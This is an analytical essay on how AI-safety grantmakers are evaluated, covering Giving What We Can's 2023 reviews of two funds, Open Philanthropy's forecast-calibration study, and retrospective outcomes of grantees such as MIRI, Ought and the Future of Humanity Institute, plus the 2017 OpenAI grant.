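People who give to a fund rely on its managers' judgment, and the later careers of its grantees are only indirect evidence of that judgment. In 2023, Giving What We Can tried to test it more directly by examining how two funds chose their grants. In 2022, Open Philanthropy checked how often its own staff's predictions about grants came true.

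### Inspecting the grantmakers

Giving What We Can runs some funds and passes much of their money to other grantmakers, so it has to decide which grantmakers to trust. In 2023 it began evaluating six organizations that make grants or recommend charities. Two of them, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund, worked on global catastrophes. The Emerging Challenges Fund is a public fund run by Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors. According to Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, the researchers spent about ten working days on each organization, much of it on planning and correspondence.

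*Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) lists what Longview let the evaluators see. The evaluators had some private information about every grant the fund had made, and almost the full internal case for several. They also saw some or all of the reasoning behind six of Longview's past grants or investigations, the questionnaires it sends to grantees, and an annotated list of its advisers. But they saw only one project that Longview had considered thoroughly but not funded, so they learned little about how it turns projects down.

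Townsend describes two grants in detail without naming them. The first was for technical work. Another funder had referred the project to Longview, which consulted two independent experts and made some of the money depend on the first year's results. The evaluators looked for gaps in Longview's argument and found none. However, they had no direct experience of the subject and had to take most of the key premises on trust, so they could confirm that Longview had reasoned carefully but not that its conclusion was right.

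The second grant is better evidence. Longview had made it several years earlier, to an organization the evaluators knew well, and had forecast what the grantee would achieve on several measures. Longview had since written two follow-up documents but had not fully checked its forecasts, which it told the evaluators it does only when it renews a grant. The evaluators checked them using public information and found that the grantee had performed at or above the level Longview expected. This is only one grant, and Townsend doesn't explain how the evaluators picked it.

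The evaluators also had a conflict of interest. Giving What We Can had proposed Longview's fund in 2022, asked Longview to run it, and written its public grant reports. It gave up this role partway through the evaluation. Townsend disclosed the conflict and criticized Giving What We Can's work for the fund. Longview's internal documents almost always included the case against a grant, but the public reports left it out.

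The Long-Term Future Fund passed its evaluation too. Giving What We Can concluded that the fund had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them, and room for much more money. It wanted the fund to record its reasons better and answer applicants faster, and attributed both problems mainly to the staff shortage Bergal described. This evaluation had similar limits, including conflicts of interest, restricted access to information and little expert advice.

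### What "top-rated" meant

Giving What We Can recommended both funds as "top-rated" and gave each half of its Risks and Resilience Fund's budget. Townsend could find no justifiable reason to think that an extra dollar would do more in one than in the other, though Giving What We Can had not found them equally good. Townsend left donors to choose according to their own views.

| | Long-Term Future Fund | Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund |
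|---|---|---|
| Typical grantee | Individuals and small, new projects | Larger organizations |
| Share of grants about AI | Higher | Lower |
| Time spent on each grant | Less | More |
| Would someone else have paid? | Less likely | More likely |
| Quality of the process | More room for improvement | Less room for improvement |

The last two rows favor different funds. Longview investigated its grants more carefully, but a donation to it was more likely to replace money from Open Philanthropy or one of Longview's wealthy clients. The donation would then be as valuable as whatever those funders did with the money they saved. Without an estimate of that value, the evaluators could not say which fund was the better choice for donors.

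The standard for a recommendation was also lower than it may sound. The evaluators originally asked whether a grantmaker reliably found the most cost-effective opportunities. Outside reviewers objected that nobody could literally meet this standard, so the evaluators instead asked whether they knew of a clearly better option. They had few options to compare in this area. Manifund was the only other funder Townsend mentions that ordinary donors could give through, and it is a platform rather than an expert evaluator. Giving What We Can had not yet examined a rival fund at the charity Founders Pledge.

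In 2023, Giving What We Can did not recommend a grants program run by Animal Charity Evaluators because another animal welfare fund looked slightly better. It said it might have recommended the program if the other fund had not existed.

One reader had assumed from the list of recommendations that the Long-Term Future Fund had passed a test comparable to GiveWell's. The evaluator of the two funds replied that the aim was to help donors do the most good given their own view of the world, and that someone very worried about AI might reasonably choose the fund even if its research were weaker than GiveWell's. That is a fair defense of the recommendation, but donors who saw the fund and GiveWell listed side by side could easily have missed the difference.

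### No second evaluation

A repeat evaluation can show whether a grantmaker has dealt with earlier criticism. Animal Charity Evaluators changed its grants program after Giving What We Can's 2023 round and won a recommendation a year later, as its staff acknowledge in a reply to *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators*. Neither of the two funds that supported AI safety got a repeat evaluation, but *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* lists both among Giving What We Can's next priorities. The 2025 round covered only GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute, which studies well-being.

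Both funds closed before it evaluated them. Longview's fund had received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Longview explained on its *Emerging Challenges Fund* page that a public fund needs sustained attention and that Longview's strength is advising major donors. It directed its donors to the Risks and Resilience Fund, which it had not evaluated in depth and which had given money to Longview's fund, among other recipients.

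Giving What We Can reports in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it approached eight potential evaluators in 2026 but could not complete as many evaluations as it wanted. It does not apply its 2023 conclusion to the Transformative AI Fund, which has new managers and a slightly different purpose. It expects to evaluate the new fund in early 2027, once the fund has made enough grants to review. Donors who gave to the Long-Term Future Fund in its last two years were therefore relying on a short evaluation from 2023.

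### Open Philanthropy's forecasts

Open Philanthropy began recording numerical forecasts about its grants in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts* page. When staff recommended a grant, they could fill in an optional table with an event, a date and a probability. For example, they might give a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in two more European countries by January 2018. Most write-ups with forecasts had three to eight. The person who made a forecast usually also decided later whether it had come true, often while considering whether to renew the grant.

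By March 2022 the staff had made 2,850 forecasts. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports that 1,345 of these were ready for scoring and that staff had judged 743 of them true or false. Another 115 were too vague, too much work to check or no longer applicable, and 487 were overdue.

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The next table combines Prieto's ten probability ranges into six.

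| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 86 | 15 | 17% |
| Over 20%, up to 40% | 133 | 44 | 33% |
| Over 40%, up to 60% | 251 | 133 | 53% |
| Over 60%, up to 80% | 224 | 151 | 67% |
| Over 80%, up to 90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| Over 90% | 8 | 5 | 63% |

These are good results except in the last row, which has only eight forecasts. A commenter on the study noticed that, in Prieto's finer ranges, events staff thought very unlikely happened slightly more often than forecast and events they thought very likely happened slightly less often, which suggests mild overconfidence. Prieto fitted a line to the results and agreed. A slope of 1 would have meant perfect calibration, and the 95% confidence interval for the slope ran from 0.77 to just under 1.

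### The Brier score

Calibration alone can make an uninformative forecaster look good. About half of the scored events happened, so someone who said "50%" every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated without telling anyone which grants would go well. The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. For each forecast, it takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and squares it. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better:

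Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Suppose a grantmaker gives an 80% chance that a new organization will hire two researchers within a year, and a 60% chance that it will publish three papers. The organization hires the researchers but publishes only one paper. The first forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the second scores (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, for an average of 0.20. Answering 50% to both questions would have scored 0.25 whatever happened.

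Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217, only modestly better than 0.25. In the slides for a workshop talk, Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, splits the score into parts:

0.217 = 0.250 + 0.004 − 0.037

The 0.250 is the score for saying 50% every time. Imperfect calibration added only 0.004. The last number, resolution, measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't. Perfect foresight would have subtracted the whole 0.250, and the staff's forecasts subtracted 0.037, or about 15% of that. The staff had a realistic sense of how much they didn't know, but had little success predicting which events would happen.

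Most of the forecasts took seconds or minutes to write, so better ones may have been possible. Untrained volunteers in their first year at the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, scored about 0.21. But they answered different questions and could update their answers, so Prieto warns against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison.

### What the study leaves out

Prieto does not report how many of the forecasts were about AI safety or how accurate those were. About a quarter of the organization's focus areas scored no better than 0.25, but Prieto does not name them, so AI safety could be one of the best areas or one of the worst.

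The staff also chose their own questions and scored their own answers. They may have preferred easy questions, or given themselves the benefit of the doubt when a result was ambiguous. Prieto told commenters on the study that only 2% of the forecasts were about something bad happening, too few to test whether the staff were too optimistic. A funder that worries about grants doing harm would want many more forecasts of bad outcomes. The overdue forecasts may also create a selection effect, because most were about active grants that might be renewed.

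One reason Open Philanthropy recorded forecasts was that checking them might make staff more accurate, but Prieto saw no sign of improvement over time. Some staff did not find the exercise valuable, partly because it had little to do with their decisions.

Coefficient Giving still has Prieto's study on its website with the March 2022 figures, and it does not seem to have published an update. In 2022, 1,448 forecasts were not yet due. Only 13% of all the forecasts looked four or more years ahead, so more than 1,000 of the 1,448 must have come due by March 2026, and an update could include them. GiveWell did a similar review of 198 resolved forecasts out of 660 it made between 2021 and 2023.

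### Milestones and their value

A grantee can reach a predicted milestone without doing any good. One of Open Philanthropy's sample forecasts gave an 80% chance that it would want to renew a grant. If that came true, it would show that staff could predict their own opinions. Another gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think the grantee's work was very good after two years. The second forecast is more useful, though the expert could also be wrong about what reduces the risk from AI.

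A Brier score gives every forecast the same weight, so a correct prediction about hiring an assistant counts as much as one about changing a government's policy. Prieto pointed out that this is one reason good foresight does not guarantee good decisions.

The problem is worse for hits-based giving, where nearly all the value may come from one grant in ten, because a funder can have an excellent Brier score and still be badly wrong about the chance of a hit. Suppose a funder makes ten grants and one becomes a hit. A forecaster who gave each grant a 10% chance of becoming a hit would get a Brier score of 0.090, and one who gave each a 2% chance would get 0.096. The scores are almost the same, but the first forecaster expected five times as many hits, a difference that could easily decide whether the program was worth funding.

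The forecasts also don't measure counterfactual impact, because staff predicted only what would happen if they made the grant. Giving What We Can's evaluators could examine some of this by reading Longview's arguments about other funders, and could see whether it had considered how a grant might do harm. But a funder can reason carefully and still be wrong, and the evaluators had no good way to find out how often this happened. Scoring forecasts identifies mistakes, including those made by people whose arguments sound convincing. Neither method measures how much a grant reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

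The two methods would work better together. The most informative part of the Longview evaluation was the check of the old grant, where outsiders scored the funder's forecasts so that the funder didn't have to score its own. Prieto considered involving outsiders at Open Philanthropy but worried about confidentiality, their lack of background knowledge, and the strain on grantees of answering their questions. Giving What We Can addressed the confidentiality problem by agreeing to keep the details private. An evaluator could review a random sample of 50 grants on the same terms and publish only the totals.

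### Do AI safety grantmakers have the right experience?

In June 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, the advocacy group that Dickens had praised, argued on the EA Forum that AI safety funders choose grants by intuition and are poorly placed to improve. The critic looked up the AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic Ventures, and none seemed to have worked as a grantmaker outside the effective altruism movement. The critic had a strong personal interest in the question, because all five funders had turned the center down and it was closing for lack of money.

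Inexperience matters less for malaria funders, who can learn from their results, but the critic thought that funders of AI policy work get too little feedback to do the same. The critic therefore wanted them to hire people from ordinary foundations and to score applications against published criteria. The critic had run funding competitions for homelessness services this way for five years. A housing program could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance.

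Grantmakers gave the critic several reasons for not doing this. One feared that applicants would try to raise their scores in useless ways, such as by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. The critic replied that funders could also score the quality of the meetings, and could overrule the total if they explained why. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said the fund deliberately included people with different principles, so it had no universal criteria. Its managers scored applications from −5 to +5 and funded those with a high enough average, but each manager decided what the numbers meant. Another manager had once suggested comparing projects by how many millionths they would take off the probability of doom, but had since concluded that such estimates were too hard to get right.

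The critic's two complaints partly weaken each other. Scoring works well for homelessness services because an apartment or an insurance policy is valuable in itself. A meeting with a congressional aide is not valuable in itself, and a grantmaker from an ordinary foundation would have no better way of finding out whether it reduced the risk from AI. Published criteria would still make decisions more consistent and help applicants understand them. In its rejection email, Open Philanthropy told the center that the center's lobbying record was not strong enough, but did not explain what kind of record would have been.

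Open Philanthropy's forecasts partly address the complaint about learning. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked there, argued in an internal guide that when staff cannot measure a grant's impact, they can at least check whether their predictions came true. Checking would show them whether they trusted a certain kind of applicant too much, though not whether that kind of applicant was worth funding.

The main argument for the existing grantmakers is that they know the work. Habryka argued in 2019 that very few people had a record of good judgment in this field and that nearly all of them had other jobs, so a fund that hired only full-time staff would make much worse decisions. Parikh gave a similar reason for closing the Long-Term Future Fund rather than hiring professionals to run it. Researchers can often recognize a plan that repeats a failed idea when an experienced foundation officer might miss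 it. But they may favor work that resembles their own. The critic counted about four people with research backgrounds for every political advocate on the funders' teams, and thought this helped explain why advocacy got so little money.

Nobody seems to have tested which kind of grantmaker chooses better. A funder could ask both kinds to forecast the results of the same applications and have somebody else score the forecasts. This would at least show which kind better predicts what grantees will do.

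## What became of the organizations that were judged

Larks and the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund gave written reasons for many of their early opinions, so readers can compare those reasons with what the organizations went on to do. To avoid favoring either closures or successes, this section covers only organizations that Larks had reviewed by the end of 2021 and that had received money from the Long-Term Future Fund or the Survival and Flourishing Fund before 2022.

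MIRI, Ought and AI Safety Camp qualify because they received grants in the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 round. AI Impacts received a later grant from the same fund, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2021 the Survival and Flourishing Fund also gave about $1.9 million to the team behind LessWrong, now Lightcone Infrastructure, and $2.1 million to the Long-Term Future Fund, so the Long-Term Future Fund also qualifies.

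The Future of Humanity Institute is connected less directly, through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which gave it practical support and received $250,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021. It is included because leaving out the field's best-known closure would make the early judgments look better than they were. Other organizations also meet the inclusion rule, so these eight are not a random sample.

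### MIRI

Larks donated to MIRI in 2016 and 2017 to support mathematics that hardly anyone else would do, but stopped in 2018, mainly because MIRI had begun to keep its research private. In April 2019, Habryka called MIRI one of the most competent teams working to improve the long-term future and expressed a lot of trust in its decisions, but did not recommend a large grant because it was unclear how much good more money would do.

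In December 2020 MIRI announced that the secret research it had started in 2017 had been a disappointment and that it was winding the work down. Most of its engineers left. Larks's opinion of MIRI barely changed, because Larks had given it little credit for that research.

Donors who followed Larks in 2018 avoided funding a program that MIRI later judged a disappointment. This supports Larks's policy, but Larks had objected to funding research that outsiders could not check, and had not predicted that it would fail. The objection would have been just as reasonable if the research had succeeded.

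MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports that the organization had become increasingly doubtful that humanity would solve the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. MIRI therefore prioritized policy, communications and technical governance research over alignment research (MIRI, 2024).

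This is MIRI's assessment of its own prospects, and it doesn't show that the mathematics was bad. But Larks had supported the work in 2016 as a long shot that would matter a lot if MIRI was right about how advanced AI would develop. Eight years later, MIRI no longer expected such work to be finished soon enough. Its new strategy also relied on persuading the public, which Larks had thought probably did more harm than good. Someone who still agreed with Larks's reasoning would have had little reason to keep donating to MIRI.

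When MIRI (2024) announced the strategy, one reader wondered whether people hired for technical knowledge could do policy and outreach work. MIRI dealt with this partly by hiring others. *MIRI Newsletter 124* (Stewart, 2025) introduced a new colleague who had been Pakistan director at the White House National Security Council, and reported that MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, had testified before a committee of the Canadian House of Commons.

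MIRI could make these changes without asking donors first. At the end of 2021 it had about $30 million, thanks to large cryptocurrency donations, and planned to spend around $6 million in 2022. At that rate the money would last until about the end of 2026. Three years later it had enough for roughly two more years (MIRI 2024), which gives the same date. MIRI's survival from 2021 to 2025 is therefore very weak evidence of what donors thought of its work in those years.

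In December 2025, MIRI (2025) held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. It received $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The $3.4 million total was 57% of the target and would have covered less than seven months of the spending MIRI had planned for 2022.

MIRI's approach makes its new work hard to review. In reply to a question about the fundraiser, someone at MIRI (2025) said the organization wanted to try various unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without exhaustively justifying each one or limiting itself to projects with "clearly legible short chains" from action to result. This is the grantee's version of hits-based giving, and it has the same drawback, since reviewers can't tell from a list of activities whether any of them was a hit.

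For 2026, MIRI (2025) planned to spend less time on new material and more on responding to the news and helping other people use what it already had. It has since started a news channel called *AI StopWatch*. MIRI has also compiled Chinese government statements about cooperating on AI governance in a memo it last updated in October 2026. These activities don't show whether a government is closer to agreeing to a halt.

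### Ought

The Long-Term Future Fund supported Ought mainly because it thought Ought had a strong team and an interesting approach to alignment that was worth trying. Ought was testing whether people could answer hard questions by breaking them into pieces small enough for others to check. If that worked, AI systems might be able to do the same, and humans could supervise them one piece at a time.

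By 2021 Ought was building Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to search and summarize scientific papers. One of Ought's founders called this a natural continuation of the earlier work. The founder argued that breaking tasks into pieces might be a safer way to train powerful AI than rewarding a system only for its final answer, and that Elicit would test how far this method could go. The founder also argued that Elicit would make AI more useful for research on policy and safety, not just for tasks where success is easy to measure.

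Elicit became a separate company from Ought in 2023 and raised money from investors. The fund's confidence in the team seems justified, at least if success means building a product that outsiders will pay for. This evidence is unusually independent, because customers and investors don't share the safety funders' reasons for wanting Ought to succeed.

But the fund had wanted a method that would make superhuman AI easier to supervise, and researchers who subscribe to save time reading papers are not judging whether it does. The leading AI companies have since relied heavily on rewarding models for correct final results, which is closer to the approach Ought had hoped to replace. The founder had wanted Ought's method to keep up with that approach or overtake it, but it has not done so in any way that changed how those companies train their models. The fund was right about the team, but its bet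 on the method has not succeeded so far.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Larks gave to the Oxford institute in 2016 because its research dealt with the problem more directly than MIRI's. By 2021 Oxford University had stopped the institute from raising money. The institute expected the ban to end in the new year and apparently had enough money to last until then.

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute described "administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020. The freeze was never lifted. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. This is the institute's side of a dispute with its university, but the freeze on fundraising fits what Larks reported at the time.

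The Future of Humanity Institute did not close for lack of donor interest or because its research had been shown to be poor, so its closure is weak evidence that donating to it was a mistake. Larks called two of its papers excellent in 2018 and another in 2021. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside the institute, had left in 2021 and could continue without it.

In 2016 Larks suggested that belonging to a university might help protect an organization from financial mismanagement. That may be true, but Larks missed the risk that the university could stop the institute from hiring or taking donations.

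### AI Impacts and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute

AI Impacts looked fragile in 2021, with only one or two people for most of the year and enough reserves to cover about half of its planned 2022 budget. Larks had made a small donation to it in 2017, the year it contributed to a survey asking hundreds of AI researchers when machines would outperform humans. Larks thought the survey was useful because it gave people estimates they could plan with and showed that many researchers took the danger seriously.

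AI Impacts repeated the survey on a larger scale, and the 2023 version had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences. Larks's reason held up well, since the organization kept doing the work that had made it valuable. Nobody seems to have measured how many people changed their plans because of the results.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute fared less well. Larks gave to it three years in a row and was impressed by its output, which in 2018 came to one paper for every $16,000 it spent. In 2021 it spent $415,000, and Larks discussed five papers led by its staff, or one for every $83,000, the same rate as in 2019.

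The institute had chosen to write fewer papers, and they may have been better. But the reason Larks gave in 2018 was high output for little money, and that no longer applied after the institute grew.

### AI Safety Camp

Habryka recommended a grant to AI Safety Camp in 2019 after hearing good reports from participants and seeing few other chances for people in Europe to work on alignment. But Habryka wasn't sure that earlier camps had achieved much, and worried that the camp could do lasting damage if it became the center of European alignment work without being good enough for that role.

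That worry now looks misplaced. The camp moved online during the pandemic, and other programs, some with far more money, opened in London. The camp kept running and remained cheap, at about $11,000 in 2020 and $30,000 in 2021. The outside assessment in 2024 found a modest number of people who had plausibly become researchers because of the camp, which fits Habryka's guess that its effects would probably be good and large enough to justify a small cost. The camp later had trouble raising money, which shows that other funders were less convinced or preferred programs that selected participants more strictly.

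### Lightcone Infrastructure

In 2021, Larks was "pretty impressed" with the seriousness and strategic sense of Lightcone's team. Lightcone's spending had risen from $500,000 in 2020 to $1.3 million in 2021, partly because it had begun to pay salaries that were generous for the movement, though still about 30% below the market rate.

Lightcone then changed its strategy substantially. It closed its shared offices in Berkeley in 2023, and Habryka explained that the team had come to doubt whether helping the surrounding community grow was good for the world. It turned a nearby hotel into the event venue Lighthaven, kept running LessWrong, and launched Lightcone Commons in 2026.

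Closing a popular office because it might be doing harm could be a sign of good strategic sense, or it could equally mean that opening the office was a mistake. Larks didn't say what would count as good strategy, so both readings fit the judgment, and nobody can really test it.

### The Long-Term Future Fund as a recipient

For Larks's last review, Larks asked organizations which other group they would most like to see funded. The Long-Term Future Fund was by far the most common answer. Larks acknowledged that some respondents might have been hoping for grants from the fund, but thought most were sincere.

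Larks would also have made the grants that received about 85% of the fund's money in 2021, and none of that year's grants seemed significantly harmful to Larks. Larks donated to the fund that year despite strong criticism of how little it told donors. Larks explained the donation by saying that the fund's support for individual researchers was extremely valuable, and that it should have enough money for skilled people to more or less make a career out of its grants.

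That hope failed quickly. FTX collapsed less than a year later, the fund raised its standards, and a researcher with a good record could no longer count on the next grant. The fund closed in 2026. Larks's concern about disclosure was better founded, because the fund reported less publicly after 2021.

The donation may still have paid for excellent grants before the fund ran short of money. But the benefit Larks described required steady funding over several years, which no single donor could provide.

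### The verdicts together

| | Early judgment and reason | What happened | Did the reason hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Larks, 2016–2017: mathematics that few others would do | Put advocacy first from 2024 | Few others did it, but MIRI no longer expected it to be ready in time |
| MIRI | Larks, 2018: outsiders can't check private research | MIRI gave up the research as a disappointment | Yes |
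| Ought | Long-Term Future Fund, 2019: strong team and interesting approach | Created a company, Elicit | Team yes, approach not so far |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Larks, 2016: directly useful research | Closed in 2024 after a dispute with Oxford | Can't be tested, and the closure is weak evidence |
| AI Impacts | Larks, 2017: influential survey | Ran larger surveys | Yes |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | Larks, 2018: high output on a small budget | Cost per paper rose fivefold | Not after it grew |
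| AI Safety Camp | Long-Term Future Fund, 2019: good reports and low cost | Kept running cheaply | Mostly |
| Lightcone | Larks, 2021: good strategic sense | Changed strategy and expanded | Can't be tested |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Larks, 2021: could support researchers' careers | Raised its standards, then closed | No |

Reviewers' reasons are easiest to check when they concern something specific, such as a survey or the cost of a paper. Praise for a team's judgment is much harder to check, and reviewers often relied on it when an organization was new and had few results.

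### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

The rule excludes Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI because neither of the two funds made it. The grant was $30 million over three years, nearly as much as the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in total. If Open Philanthropy's record depends on a few very large successes or failures, this grant could matter more than all the cases above.

OpenAI was then a nonprofit with reported pledges of about $1 billion, and Larks had doubted in 2016 that it was the best place for additional donations. Open Philanthropy also expected its money to have relatively little effect, and hoped mainly to influence how OpenAI handled safety and governance. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement.

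Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties to the grant's recipient. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

An early critic, the blogger Ben Hoffman, argued in 2017 that the funder had given more for its board seat than it appeared to. If OpenAI did not need the money, Hoffman reasoned, it must have been getting something else, most obviously the endorsement of a funder known for worrying about AI risk. Others in the field have since argued that such support helped OpenAI recruit people who cared about safety and speed up a dangerous race.

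Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI may have mattered more than either side thought. OpenAI later reported that it had received about $130 million in donations, far less than the pledges, so Open Philanthropy supplied nearly a quarter of the total. Without the grant, OpenAI might have grown more slowly or looked for investors sooner.

The grant's influence on OpenAI is harder to trace. In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, controlled by the nonprofit's board, on which Karnofsky sat. Most of OpenAI's safety team left around the end of 2020, and several of them founded Anthropic with Amodei. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after the grant had ended, and Helen Toner, who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave,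 Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

If the aim was to give people worried about AI risk a lasting say in how OpenAI was run, the grant had failed by the end of 2023. The board had enough formal power to remove Altman but couldn't keep him out. But Toner was not Open Philanthropy's representative, and the grant did not cause everything that happened on the board six years later. Karnofsky may also have improved decisions between 2017 and 2021 that outsiders never heard about. A defender could add that without the grant, OpenAI would probably still have become a leading company, with a board that cared less about safety.

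Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, does not seem to have published a full review of the grant. Such a review would need to cover which decisions Karnofsky changed, what the endorsement was worth to OpenAI, and whether the same people would have had as much influence without paying for it. Karnofsky knows more than almost anyone about the first question, but he would be a poor choice to answer it because he has since married Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and taken a job there. An outsider would need access to confidential board discussions. Even so, a funder that made such a large grant in the hope of influencing governance could at least publish its own view of how it turned out.

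### Approval as a cause of success

A funder can look like a good judge of organizations because its money keeps them running. Suppose a funder chooses five of ten equally good organizations at random. With the grants, four of those five survive, while only one of the five unfunded organizations does.

A funder's approval also attracts money from others. The Long-Term Future Fund knew this when it supported Ought. It wanted to make Ought less dependent on two funders, and it had made its previous grant partly to show applicants the kind of organization it liked. Similarly, the Survival and Flourishing Fund promised to match donations to MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, which gave other donors a reason to contribute. A later reviewer who cites the $1.8 million as independent support for that fund's opinion of MIRI will be counting some of the fund's own influence.

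A large funder's approval can also make earlier donations unimportant. Larks gave to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2018, when it had about two years of reserves. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave the center $12 million, and its reserves rose to about six years. The center probably would have done much the same work without Larks's money.

The funders' loyalty to Lightcone is harder to separate from their judgment of its work. Habryka, who leads Lightcone, helped develop the S-process, and several of Lightcone's strongest supporters have known the team for years. They may keep giving because they have seen good work up close, or because they would find it painful to stop. But Lightcone reported in 2024 that it had lost Open Philanthropy's support, which makes Moskovitz's $3 million in 2026 more informative than another grant from a funder who had never stopped giving.

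Reviewers can look for evidence that grant money alone could not have produced, such as Elicit's customers. MIRI's admission of disappointment is another example, because an organization has little to gain from exaggerating its failures.

The more serious gap concerns the organizations that funders turned down. Some closed, some never started, and others found money elsewhere and may have done well. The Center for AI Policy is unusual because its head published a long account of being rejected by five funders. If it had closed without that account, a reviewer might have taken the closure as proof that the funders were right, even though their refusals caused it.

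In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund showed Larks the applications it had narrowly rejected in its May round. Larks thought some were decent projects and would have been happy to fund them. Nobody seems to have published what became of the rejected projects. The fund's managers could still look them up and compare them with the weakest applications they accepted in the same round.
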